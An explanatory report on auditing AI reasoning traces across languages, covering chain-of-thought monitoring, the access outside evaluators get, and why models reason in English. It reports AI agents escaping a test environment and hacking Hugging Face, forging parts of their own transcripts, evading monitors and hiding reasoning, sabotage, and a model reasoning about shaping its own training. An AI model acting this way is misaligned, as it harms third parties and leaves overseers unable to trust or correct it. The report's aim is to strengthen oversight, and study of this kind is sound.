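# Language and the auditing of AI reasoning across countries

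## What it means to audit an AI model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning as text before they answer. Auditors can read that text to check whether a model made a mistake or misbehaved. The reasoning is mostly in English, even when the question and the answer are in another language, but many of the authorities that may have to read it work in Greek, Korean, Portuguese or Arabic.

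Take a Greek authority that receives a complaint about a housing benefit. The ministry uses an AI system to screen applications. One applicant wrote to it in Greek, and the system turned her down in Greek, citing a missing document. Before those few lines the model had produced several pages of English, in which it went through the eligibility rules, remarked on her surname and then settled on the document. The officials have to decide whether the reason in the letter was the real one, and most of what bears on that is in English. (The case is invented. Greek is a realistic choice, though: researchers who looked at base models, the raw models that developers later train into products, found that these did not reason in Greek.)

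The English pages are a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, also called its chain of thought. The authority is an auditor, anyone outside the development team who examines a model to judge its safety or legality. Public institutes and private evaluators are also auditors, and private evaluators do most of the publicly documented reading of traces.

### What a trace can tell an auditor

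A language model writes piece by piece, and each piece it has written becomes part of the input for the next. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, built an argument on this. Their position paper, with some forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, starts from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. For each piece of text, a Transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Nothing gets from a later layer back to an earlier one except by way of the text. So a chain of reasoning with more sequential steps than the stack allows has to go through the trace, which serves as working memory. Models also learned language from human writing, and tend to use words in their ordinary senses. It follows that on hard enough tasks some of the real reasoning must appear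 in the trace, and that people can, by default, understand it. (For "people", an official in Athens has to read "people who know English".)

A model may still write out its reasoning on easier tasks, but only out of habit, and Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that depends on this habit less robust. This is a problem in the housing case because a current model can probably easily check an application against a list of rules without writing anything down. The surname could therefore have swayed the decision without appearing in the trace.

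Even so, auditors have learned a good deal from traces. Models that exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's sabotage". Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, describes the trace as a primary way to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested, which matters because a model that does may behave better than usual. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a monitor that sees only a model's actions and final outputs does far worse than one that reads its trace. A monitor is usually a language model that scores or flags another model's output.

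The largest investigation so far to rely on reasoning traces followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI said that its current trace monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR found that the agents had altered roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out more skillful forgeries that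 it had missed.

A trace may be inaccurate even if nobody has tampered with it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) explains that faithfulness cannot be measured directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning and compare the trace with it. Researchers instead use indirect measures such as reliance, which they test by altering the trace and seeing how much the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the trace may have contributed little to it.

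Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two other measures, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same answer. They used an automated grader to score five models on hard problems that the models had solved, and the average scores on both measures were between 95% and nearly 100% of the maximum. But under their definition, a trace in a different language from the prompt scores zero for legibility, which bears directly on the Greek case. In their example, a model works out the answer to an English question about the sides of a triangle in flawless German, and its trace scores 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

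They justify the rule on the grounds that an unexpected change of language is an anomaly worth flagging, and that the first person to check a model is likely to be the one who prompted it, without a translator at hand. They concede that the rule may not work for a model with one dominant language of reasoning, which is the ordinary situation for anyone who writes in Greek to a model that reasons in English. Their problem sets are in English, so the high scores measure legibility only for readers of English. If the same questions were asked in Greek and the traces stayed the same, legibility would drop to zero by definition.

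A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The trace may omit the information that matters, it may contain that information in a form that readers can't easily understand, or it may state everything clearly and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. A foreign language makes the trace harder to understand and wrong conclusions more likely, though it doesn't remove any information. Translation is the obvious remedy for both problems, but a bad translation can leave out the information that matters.

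### Why the opportunity is fragile

Korbak and colleagues called trace monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of how the model reaches them, and in earlier experiments models trained with similar rewards drifted away from readable English. If developers reward the trace itself for being short or inoffensive, the traces may look good but reflect less of the actual reasoning. New designs could also let a model do long reasoning in internal numbers instead of text.

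There are signs of the last worry in models of the usual kind. In September 2026 the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI's new model Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) adds that, when Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that developers can train models to be easier to monitor, including models that had already become harder to monitor. It is not yet known whether the gains outlast further training.

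For an auditor, a trace is therefore better evidence of harmful reasoning than of its absence. If the model in the housing case wrote that it was refusing the application because of the surname, the officials have nearly conclusive evidence that the surname affected the decision. If it wrote only about the missing document, they have learned little, because a trace can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens elsewhere in the model, as Korbak and colleagues warn.

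### Who gets to see the trace

All of this assumes that the auditor has the trace. With the fullest access, an auditor can read the raw trace word for word. With less access, the auditor sees only a summary that the developer's software makes from the trace, and it could easily leave out a passing remark about a surname. With the least access, the auditor sees only the answer.

Ordinary users get the raw trace mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With the leading closed models, they generally see a summary or nothing. To compare its own models with outside models that had full traces, OpenAI used a small DeepSeek model, Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek and Kimi are Chinese and open-weight, and the Claude model dates from early 2025. Korbak and colleagues declined to say whether developers should show traces to users. Users could spot and report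 problems, but a company whose traces are public has a strong incentive to train them to look safe, which could make them unreliable as evidence.

Evaluators who work under contract or by agreement get much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, use their most capable internal models and read the raw traces.

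Regulators routinely receive less material than METR did by private agreement, though the law may give them further powers. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report includes evaluations, safety measures, reports from external evaluators, and five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW does not mention reasoning traces.

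Evaluators who work inside the companies have the deepest access. Anthropic was the first to allow this, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) sets out the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

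Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the comparison to bank examiners when Anthropic first pledged such access in September, because a bank can't dismiss its examiner, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

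OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.
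- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to records of what the model wrote during it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* expressly includes raw chains of thought, from at least one internal-only model among others, but Transluce may publish results only about released models.
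- Goodfire will analyse what goes on inside the models, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access falls short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

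Only a handful of people outside the companies read raw traces from the leading closed models, and they work in English. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that his colleague Bronson Schoen has probably read more of this material than anyone else alive, a remark that The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* takes as its premise. METR is in Berkeley, California (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), Transluce is an American nonprofit, Goodfire is a San Francisco company and Apollo began in London. All of them announce and report their work in English. Transluce's published terms cover access, pay, the choice of staff, disputes and publication, but not language. A Greek authority that relies on these evaluators gets English findings about mostly English traces, after the developer has made its redactions.

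### Accountability, and the steps from trace to finding

*Suspicious Minds*, an article by O'Keefe and Winter (2026) for the legal site Lawfare, gives legal authorities a reason to care about how a model reasons as well as what it does. It argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not reduce "scrutability", the possibility of inspecting how a system reasons. The article begins with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. In others, Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

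The law often treats the same act differently depending on its purpose. An AI agent that runs a command on a stranger's server by mistake may leave the same log entries as one that does so to cover its tracks. A court would infer a human suspect's purpose from messages and testimony. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is its reasoning trace, which in the housing case may be the only place where a discriminatory reason was ever put into words.

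Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, whatever went on inside the product. This handles compensation tolerably well without anyone having to read a trace of the model's reasoning. It is less useful to an official deciding whether a ministry may keep using the system, because the official needs to know what went wrong and whether it will happen again.

If accountability does need reasoning that someone can inspect, it matters who can inspect it. A court in London can inspect an English reasoning trace more easily than a court in Athens can. There are four steps between the model and the Greek authority's decision, and information can be lost at each.

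1. The model writes the trace. Which language does it use (its thinking language), and can anyone get it to reason in Greek without making its answers worse or its trace less faithful?
2. Someone, or more likely some program, translates the trace. Do the hedges, the technical terms and the stray remark about a surname survive, and would anybody notice if they didn't?
3. People or automated graders read it. How much more do they miss in Greek than they would in English?
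4. The authority relies on it in a legal decision. Which version counts if the English and the Greek differ, and who has to supply the translation and pay for it?

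## Which language models reason in, and why it is usually English

In the housing case, nobody told the model to reason in English. The applicant wrote in Greek, the letter went out in Greek, and the ministry may never have asked which language the model reasoned in. Most of the models that researchers have measured use English for this reasoning by default, and many keep using it when asked not to.

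### What researchers have measured

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, simply asked. In work they published in October 2025, they put general-knowledge questions to eight open-weight models in fifteen languages, and added a request to think in the language of the question. For German it was one sentence, meaning "Please always think in German." They then split each trace into sentences, ran a language-identification program over them and worked out what share of the trace was in the language they had asked for. This share is called language compliance. Here are some of the results, in percent:

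| Model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 96 | 67 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 97 | 87 | 95 | 91 | 83 | 7 | 20 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 97 | 85 | 17 | 17 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 96 | 88 | 87 | 5 | 37 | 40 | 17 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 95 | 86 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 6 | 1 |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The R1 models are smaller counterparts to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on examples that it had largely generated with its own bigger models. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

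Qwen3-14B hardly ever followed the request in any language in the table except English and Chinese. It had little trouble understanding the questions, though, and got 74% of them right in German, against 77% in English, while writing only 1% of its reasoning in German. In Bengali it got 69% right and wrote none of its reasoning in Bengali. A user who saw only the answers would have no reason to suspect that the model was reasoning in another language.

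The R1 models are less consistent. When asked to reason in German, the 7B model wrote nearly all its reasoning in German, the 14B model 17%, and the 32B model 87%, though the 32B model wrote only 5% in French when asked. No model exceeded 20% in Bengali or Yoruba. Compliance also depends on the task. On school mathematics problems, R1-Qwen-14B rose from 17% to 89% in German, and R1-Llama-70B rose from 1% to 80% in Bengali. Qwen3-14B stayed at 2% in German on the same problems but reached 97% in Russian, and it isn't clear why. The Greek authority could therefore infer very little about compliance on housing applications from a figure measured on school mathematics.

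Zhao and colleagues did not test Greek, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, August 2026) provides figures for it. The two researchers, who work for an AI company in Athens, gave Greek questions on mathematics, commonsense and logic to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. (They call these "base" models to distinguish them from the Greek-reasoning versions they went on to train, but both are finished models, as their developers released them.) They counted a reasoning trace as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek, leaving aside computer code and mathematical notation. No trace met this threshold on a set of 1,000 questions, and none from either model did on the full set of 5,156.

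Only 4.2% of these 1,000 traces were purely English, and in the median trace a third of the letters were Greek. The traces were framed in English, with openings such as "We need to answer a multiple-choice question in Greek", but included Greek text, much of it presumably quoted from the question. Greece has its own open models, Meltemi and Krikri, which answer in Greek, but according to Kirouane and Petrocheilos, no released version of either writes out its reasoning in Greek.

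A month earlier, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) had reported how often Qwen-3-8B's reasoning traces contained Japanese. When the questions were in Japanese, the figure was 34% for hard science questions, 33% for mathematics problems and 43% for programming tasks. When they were in English, it was 0% on all five of the paper's tests.

The Japanese figures are based on a lenient rule. Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained even one character of hiragana, a script used in Japanese but not Chinese, so a trace would count even if its only Japanese was a phrase quoted from the question. About 96% of the 1,000 Greek traces would have counted as Greek under a similar rule, but none did under the rule that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used. Readers therefore need to know how a developer counted before they can interpret a percentage of this kind in its documentation.

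### How training leads to English

Models usually reason in English because of ordinary training decisions, most of which have nothing to do with language. Developers don't set out to build models that Greek officials can't follow.

A model starts by learning to predict text, most of it in a few languages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model R1 was built on was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), mostly in Chinese and English. A substantial part was mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many problems worked out step by step, presumably mostly in those two languages.

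Jinnai's training runs illustrate how much the early text matters. Jinnai rewarded Qwen-3-8B for reasoning in Japanese. After 4,000 steps, 6 of 192 sampled traces contained any Japanese. After 15,000 steps it was still 6, and the Japanese appeared only where a task had explicitly asked for Japanese output. Swallow, a version of the same model trained on a large amount of extra Japanese text, reached 100% within a few hundred steps. Jinnai argues that a reward can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and Qwen-3-8B almost never reasoned in Japanese. The extra Japanese text was not the only difference between the models, because Swallow's makers had also trained it to follow instructions and to reason in English. But that training seems unlikely to have increased its use of Japanese, and the gap between 3% and 100% is very large.

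Developers next show the model worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek assembled about 600,000 for R1. The largest group was mathematics, and those examples were mainly in Chinese and English. DeepSeek trained the small R1 models in the table above on the same collection, plus about 200,000 examples of other tasks. This helps explain why the small models are consistent in English and Chinese but erratic in other languages. It isn't the full explanation, because the 7B and 14B models learned from the same examples, yet one wrote 95% of its reasoning in German and the other 17%.

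Training examples with reasoning traces barely exist in smaller languages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos assembled 59,107 Greek examples for their own training, but had to generate the traces for all but 894. Jinnai used a language model to translate traces into Japanese, and most of the training problems stayed in English because there was too little Japanese material in mathematics and coding.

Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that turn out well. Guo and colleagues set out the procedure for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt scored points for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, and the language made no difference to the score. The training program then compared each attempt's score, r, with the scores of the whole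 group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gets a question in Greek and writes eight attempts in English and eight in Greek. Six of the English attempts and three of the Greek ones are correct. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0. All sixteen use the markers properly, so the points for format cancel out. The mean is 9/16, or about 0.56, and the standard deviation is about 0.50. A correct attempt then has an advantage of about +0.88, and a wrong one about −1.13. The advantages of the English attempts add up to about +3.0 and those of the Greek ones to about −3.0. The program has pushed the model towards English, although the scoring doesn't reward the use of English. Next time the model will probably write more than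 eight of its attempts in English, which favours English further.

The numbers are invented, but earlier studies that Jinnai cites support the assumption behind them, that models are right more often when they reason in English. Every question in DeepSeek's actual training was in Chinese or English, so the situation in the Greek example never came up.

Length may add to the effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, and DeepSeek, like other developers, limited the number of tokens in each attempt. Long reasoning in Greek would therefore reach the limit sooner and fail more often. This is a guess based on the token counts, and the limit was probably high enough not to matter for most questions.

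The depth of the preference for English inside a model is harder to determine. Jinnai used the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a model would produce if its computation stopped at a given layer. At the first word of the trace, Qwen-3-8B turned to English at an earlier layer than Swallow did. Swallow closely resembled the Japanese-reasoning model that Jinnai had trained from it until the last few layers, where only Swallow turned to English. In Swallow, at least, the preference for English seems to appear late in the computation. Jinnai treats the results as only suggestive, and the method can't reliably distinguish Japanese from Chinese because the two share so many characters.

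### Traces that mix languages

Rewarding only answers can also produce traces that switch between languages. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace, and Guo and colleagues suspect this happened because its training text was mostly in those two languages.

In the Greek tests, Kirouane and Petrocheilos labelled the language of each sentence by hand in samples of about 150 traces. They counted 16.4 switches per 100 sentences for Qwen3.6 and 9.7 for GPT-OSS. Qwen's median trace was about 1,000 words long, so if its sentences averaged twelve words, a typical trace would change language roughly fourteen times.

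A trace like this may mislead a Greek official more than one entirely in English. She would recognise the applicant's name, the wording of the rule and the phrases from the application, and could easily think she had understood the gist. But the reasoning that connects them, including anything the model inferred from the surname, would be in English.

DeepSeek dealt with mixing in several ways when it built R1. It had another model translate the reasoning in its starting examples into the language of the question, and it later threw out examples that mixed languages. It also added a language-consistency reward to the score:

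language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace of 1,000 words with 900 in the target language therefore earned an extra 0.9.

To test the extra reward, Guo and colleagues trained a 7B model with and without it. The traces' language consistency held steady with the reward but declined steadily without it as training went on. This decline is the most direct evidence available that reinforcement learning for correct answers can make a model's language drift. The model trained with the reward did about as well on mathematics as the one trained without it, and slightly worse on coding. Guo and colleagues accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

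The method did not help speakers of languages other than Chinese and English. All the questions were in those two languages, so they were presumably the reward's only target languages. Guo and colleagues warn that R1 might reason, and even answer, in English when the question is in neither language. The reward also measures the trace as a whole. Ten English words in a 1,000-word Chinese trace lower the reward by only 0.01, although those words could be the ones an auditor most needs to see. Kirouane and Petrocheilos labelled individual sentences because a figure for the whole trace misses such short passages.

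### When the trace is in Chinese

English-speaking auditors may also be unable to read a model's reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues asked questions in Chinese and requested Chinese reasoning, the eight models wrote between 67% and 92% of it in Chinese. If a company in Shanghai uses one of these models to deal with its customers, an auditor in London or Berkeley may well need a translator to read the traces.

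That auditor can get around the problem by asking her questions in English, because about 95% to 97% of the reasoning then comes back in English. A Greek auditor who writes in Greek does not get this result. Using English helps only with tests that the auditor designs, however. A model may behave differently with Chinese customers than with an English-speaking tester, and after an incident the auditor has to take the transcripts as they are. For example, METR and Redwood Research could not have rerun the break-in at Hugging Face in a language of their choice.

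Zhao and colleagues also found some Chinese in traces for questions in other languages, though less often than English. *GLM-5's thinking process shows consistent language switching*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a long philosophical conversation that a user held in French in February 2026 with GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The traces were in French for ordinary questions and often in English for questions about the model's own nature. All six times the user pasted an earlier trace back in and asked for an analysis of it, the new trace was in Chinese.

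The user takes this as a possible sign of layers in the model's self-awareness, but grants that the mix of languages in its training is the first explanation to consider. It is very weak evidence for anything general, because it comes from one conversation, during which the user pointed out the pattern to the model and may have helped to keep it going. Still, if traces can change language with the subject, an auditor who finds the first few exchanges readable can't assume that the rest will be.

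It would therefore be useful to know what language GLM-5.3, a later model in the series, was reasoning in when Apollo Research examined it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reported on 15 October that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape future models. In some traces, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced in training and make similar actions more likely later. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman are worried because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over. Their introduction doesn't mention the language of the reasoning, so the finding can't be counted as a case of Chinese reasoning or of English reasoning by a Chinese model.

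The language matters here because the researchers noticed the behaviour without looking for it, while reading transcripts from routine evaluations in settings that mentioned neither training nor future models. A reader can notice such behaviour by chance in a language she knows, but if she first has to decide which transcripts are worth translating, she has to suspect something already.

### What this says about the closed models

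All these measurements come from open-weight models, and none of them covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

English is still the best guess for those three when the question is in Greek. Their developers are American companies, and the causes described above would apply to any developer that trains mostly on English text and examples and rewards correct answers in any language. GPT-OSS-20B offers a hint about OpenAI, which trained it, because none of its traces passed the Greek test. But it is a small model, and a company that wanted its main products to reason in the user's language could train them to do so.

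Ordinary users can't find out which language these models reason in by repeating the Greek test, because they generally don't see the raw traces. A summary in Greek wouldn't settle the question, because the software could have written it from an English trace. Developers can check the raw traces, and so could outside evaluators who have access to them. The evaluators would need to ask each model a thousand questions in Greek and count the Greek and Latin letters in its traces.

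## Making a model reason in the auditor's language

Suppose the Greek authority lets the ministry keep its screening system on condition that the model reasons in Greek. The supplier could write the first words of each trace in Greek, tell the model to use Greek, train it on Greek traces, or reward it for using Greek during reinforcement learning.

None of this helps with the case the officials already have, because the trace that mentions the applicant's surname is in English. If they run her application again on a model that reasons in Greek, they will get the reasoning behind a new decision, which may differ from the reasoning behind the old one.

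### Telling the model which language to use

An instruction costs one sentence in the prompt, and usually the trace comes out in whatever language the model would have used anyway. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos told Qwen3.6 to reason in Greek, 72% of its traces were in English, the rest were mixed, and none passed their test for Greek. (That is odd, because only about 4% were purely English when the model had no instruction at all.)

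How often a model follows an instruction to reason in a particular language depends on the language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models on hard mathematics and science questions in eleven languages. R1-Qwen-32B reasoned in Russian almost every time they asked for it, but when they asked for French, it nearly always reasoned in English, as did the full-size DeepSeek-R1. When they posed competition problems in Japanese and asked for Japanese reasoning, about 80% of the traces were in Chinese and 9% in Japanese, so an auditor who read only Japanese would have needed a translator for most of them.

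Instructing a model to reason in the auditor's language does little harm to accuracy, mostly because the instruction has little effect. The risk is that a supplier could truthfully certify that it instructs its model to reason in Greek even if every trace is still in English.

### Writing the first words of the trace

A prefix is harder for the model to ignore. Whoever runs the model inserts a short sentence in the target language just after the marker that opens the trace, and the model continues from there. This works because text usually continues in the language it starts in. Zhao and colleagues used a sentence meaning "By request, I will begin to think in German".

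The effect on compliance is large, but the effect on accuracy varies a good deal. These are some of Zhao and colleagues' results on general-knowledge questions, in percent:

| Model and language | Compliance with instruction | Compliance with prefix | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Yoruba | 7 | 91 | 42 | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B, German | 1 | 89 | 74 | 64 |
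| R1-Llama-70B, Yoruba | 9 | 94 | 40 | 36 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, French | 5 | 97 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen3-32B, Hindi | 0 | 67 | 58 | 73 |
| Qwen3-32B, Bengali | 0 | 85 | 51 | 65 |

The questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about 25% right. Qwen3-14B did worse than that in Yoruba, presumably because some of its traces never reached a usable answer. All eight models lost accuracy in Yoruba, but the three largest lost only two to four points.

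The prefix may have improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy in Hindi and Bengali by correcting a problem caused by the instruction, rather than by making the model reason in the user's language. With only the instruction, Qwen3-32B got 58% right in Hindi, while the smaller Qwen3-14B got 70%. In Spanish, the prefix got Qwen3-32B to write only 42% of its reasoning in the language, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 55%.

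The effect on accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. For R1-Qwen-32B, Qi and colleagues' prefix raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% on competition mathematics, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. Accuracy also fell on graduate-level science questions, from 40% to 33%, but rose on school mathematics, from 70% to 72%. These figures are averages over all eleven languages, including English.

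To find where accuracy is lost, Zhao and colleagues swapped reasoning traces between languages. They gave R1-Qwen-14B a school mathematics problem in one language with a trace it had written for the same problem in another, and had it answer straight away. It got 40% of the Chinese questions right with traces from Telugu, a language of southern India, and 87% of the Telugu questions right with Chinese traces. So the model could understand the Telugu questions well enough, but it reasoned badly in Telugu. It usually did better with the Telugu and Swahili traces when the researchers first ran them through Google Translate into English. The model seems to reason worse in a small language and also to make worse use of reasoning written in one.

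Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add a prefix to its reasoning trace. With a closed model, usually only the developer can write inside the trace, so an outside auditor would have to ask the developer to add the prefix.

### Training on traces in the language

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, each with a question, a trace in the target language and an answer. The resulting model should reason in that language without being prompted to.

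Good training examples are hard to get. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that when they asked a language model to translate an English trace, it returned a tidy summary. They wanted traces that included mistakes and corrections, so they had commercial models solve each question afresh in Greek, and kept a trace only if its final answer was right. Auditors should care about this too, because a model that learns from tidy summaries will probably write them, leaving out the points where its reasoning changed.

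The training succeeded in getting the models to reason in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned four models, one from Alibaba, one from OpenAI and two from NVIDIA, and between 97.4% and 98.1% of the models' traces for Greek questions were in Greek. In the samples the researchers labelled sentence by sentence, the models no longer switched languages.

The effect of fine-tuning on accuracy is harder to measure. On the full set of Greek questions, the Qwen model that the researchers released scored 73.7, down from 80.6 before fine-tuning. They also trained one version of the model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting values. Those runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Because this range of 7.7 points is larger than the 6.9-point loss, they do not attribute the loss to the training method.

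That is fair, but it doesn't show that models can reason in Greek without losing accuracy. Noise of this size can hide a real loss as easily as produce a false one, and three runs of one model are weak evidence about the other three models. One of the NVIDIA models fell from 86.6 to 71.5 on mathematics, about twice the swing. Formatting explains much of the loss in some of the other models, which often left out the answer line that the scoring program looks for. When the fine-tuned Qwen model included that line, it got 95.8% of the mathematics right, compared with 96.0% before. But the NVIDIA model left the line out of only 1.7% of its mathematics answers, so most of its loss must have another cause.

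The best evidence that the language itself does little harm is a smaller comparison by Kirouane and Petrocheilos. They gave a fine-tuned model the same questions and varied only the language of the trace, keeping the language of the answer fixed. The difference was 1.4 points, well within the noise.

Running costs are easier to measure. They rise with the number of tokens, and Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many per word as English. But fine-tuning also changed how much the models wrote. These are the median tokens per trace:

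| Model | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1,788 | 586 |
| NVIDIA's NemotronH | 681 | 638 |
| GPT-OSS | 396 | 640 |

Qwen's running cost fell by about two-thirds because its traces had 3.7 times fewer words, while GPT-OSS became more expensive. The ministry would welcome Qwen's savings, but the officials might not, because a model that writes less has fewer occasions to mention a surname, and none of the study's six measures would reveal that omission.

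Training can also make the reasoning language too hard to change. An early version of the Greek Qwen model, which had learned to reason only in Greek, did not follow an instruction to reason in English on any of 1,000 Greek questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then trained on Greek problems and traces paired with their English originals. After that, all four models reasoned in Greek about Greek questions and in English about English ones. When asked to reason in English about a Greek question, GPT-OSS complied 62.5% of the time, Qwen 44.8%, and the two NVIDIA models never. An evaluator in Berkeley studying how such a model treats Greek applicants would have to read its reasoning in Greek, and would face the same language problem that the Greek officials face now. Because the same training produced such different results, Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend testing separately whether each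 model can switch languages on request.

Far smaller efforts have some effect. Qi and colleagues trained a 7B model on as few as 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in that language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

These tests mostly cover general knowledge, commonsense, logic, mathematics and science, whereas deciding on a housing benefit is more a matter of judgement. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, got more encouraging results on moral dilemmas in six languages. Their method has a model choose relevant ideas from ethics and psychology and reason with them in the user's language. They trained each model on its own reasoning, keeping only the traces that led to the right decision. For Qwen3-4B, the share of reasoning in the user's language rose by 62 points, and the score on their main test, which balances performance across the possible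 verdicts, rose from 58.8 to 62.8. The training taught moral reasoning and language together, so the higher score may have nothing to do with the language. But the result shows that a model can switch to the user's language without getting worse at a task of this kind.

### Rewarding the language

A developer can also add a language reward to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did to keep R1 from mixing Chinese and English. Jinnai's reward for reasoning in Japanese worked only with Swallow, the version of Qwen with extra Japanese training.

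Even then, the model needed help to start learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all score the same. When Jinnai skipped the preliminary training on Japanese traces, 58% of batches on average were like this, compared with fewer than 7% with that training. Jinnai also made the first rewards lenient, giving separate points for the format, for using Japanese and for a correct answer, and introduced stricter rules later.

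The finished model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every test, including those in English. It did about as well as models that reason in English on most of the English tests, but worse on the Japanese ones. It also did worse than Swallow on questions about everyday morality in Japan (86.7% against 88.3%) and on a test of cultural bias (85.8% against 97.9%). Jinnai attributes the weaker results to the training problems, which were mostly mathematics, coding and logic. Jinnai concludes that ability alone does not yet justify reasoning in Japanese, and that its value lies in traces that Japanese speakers can read and audit.

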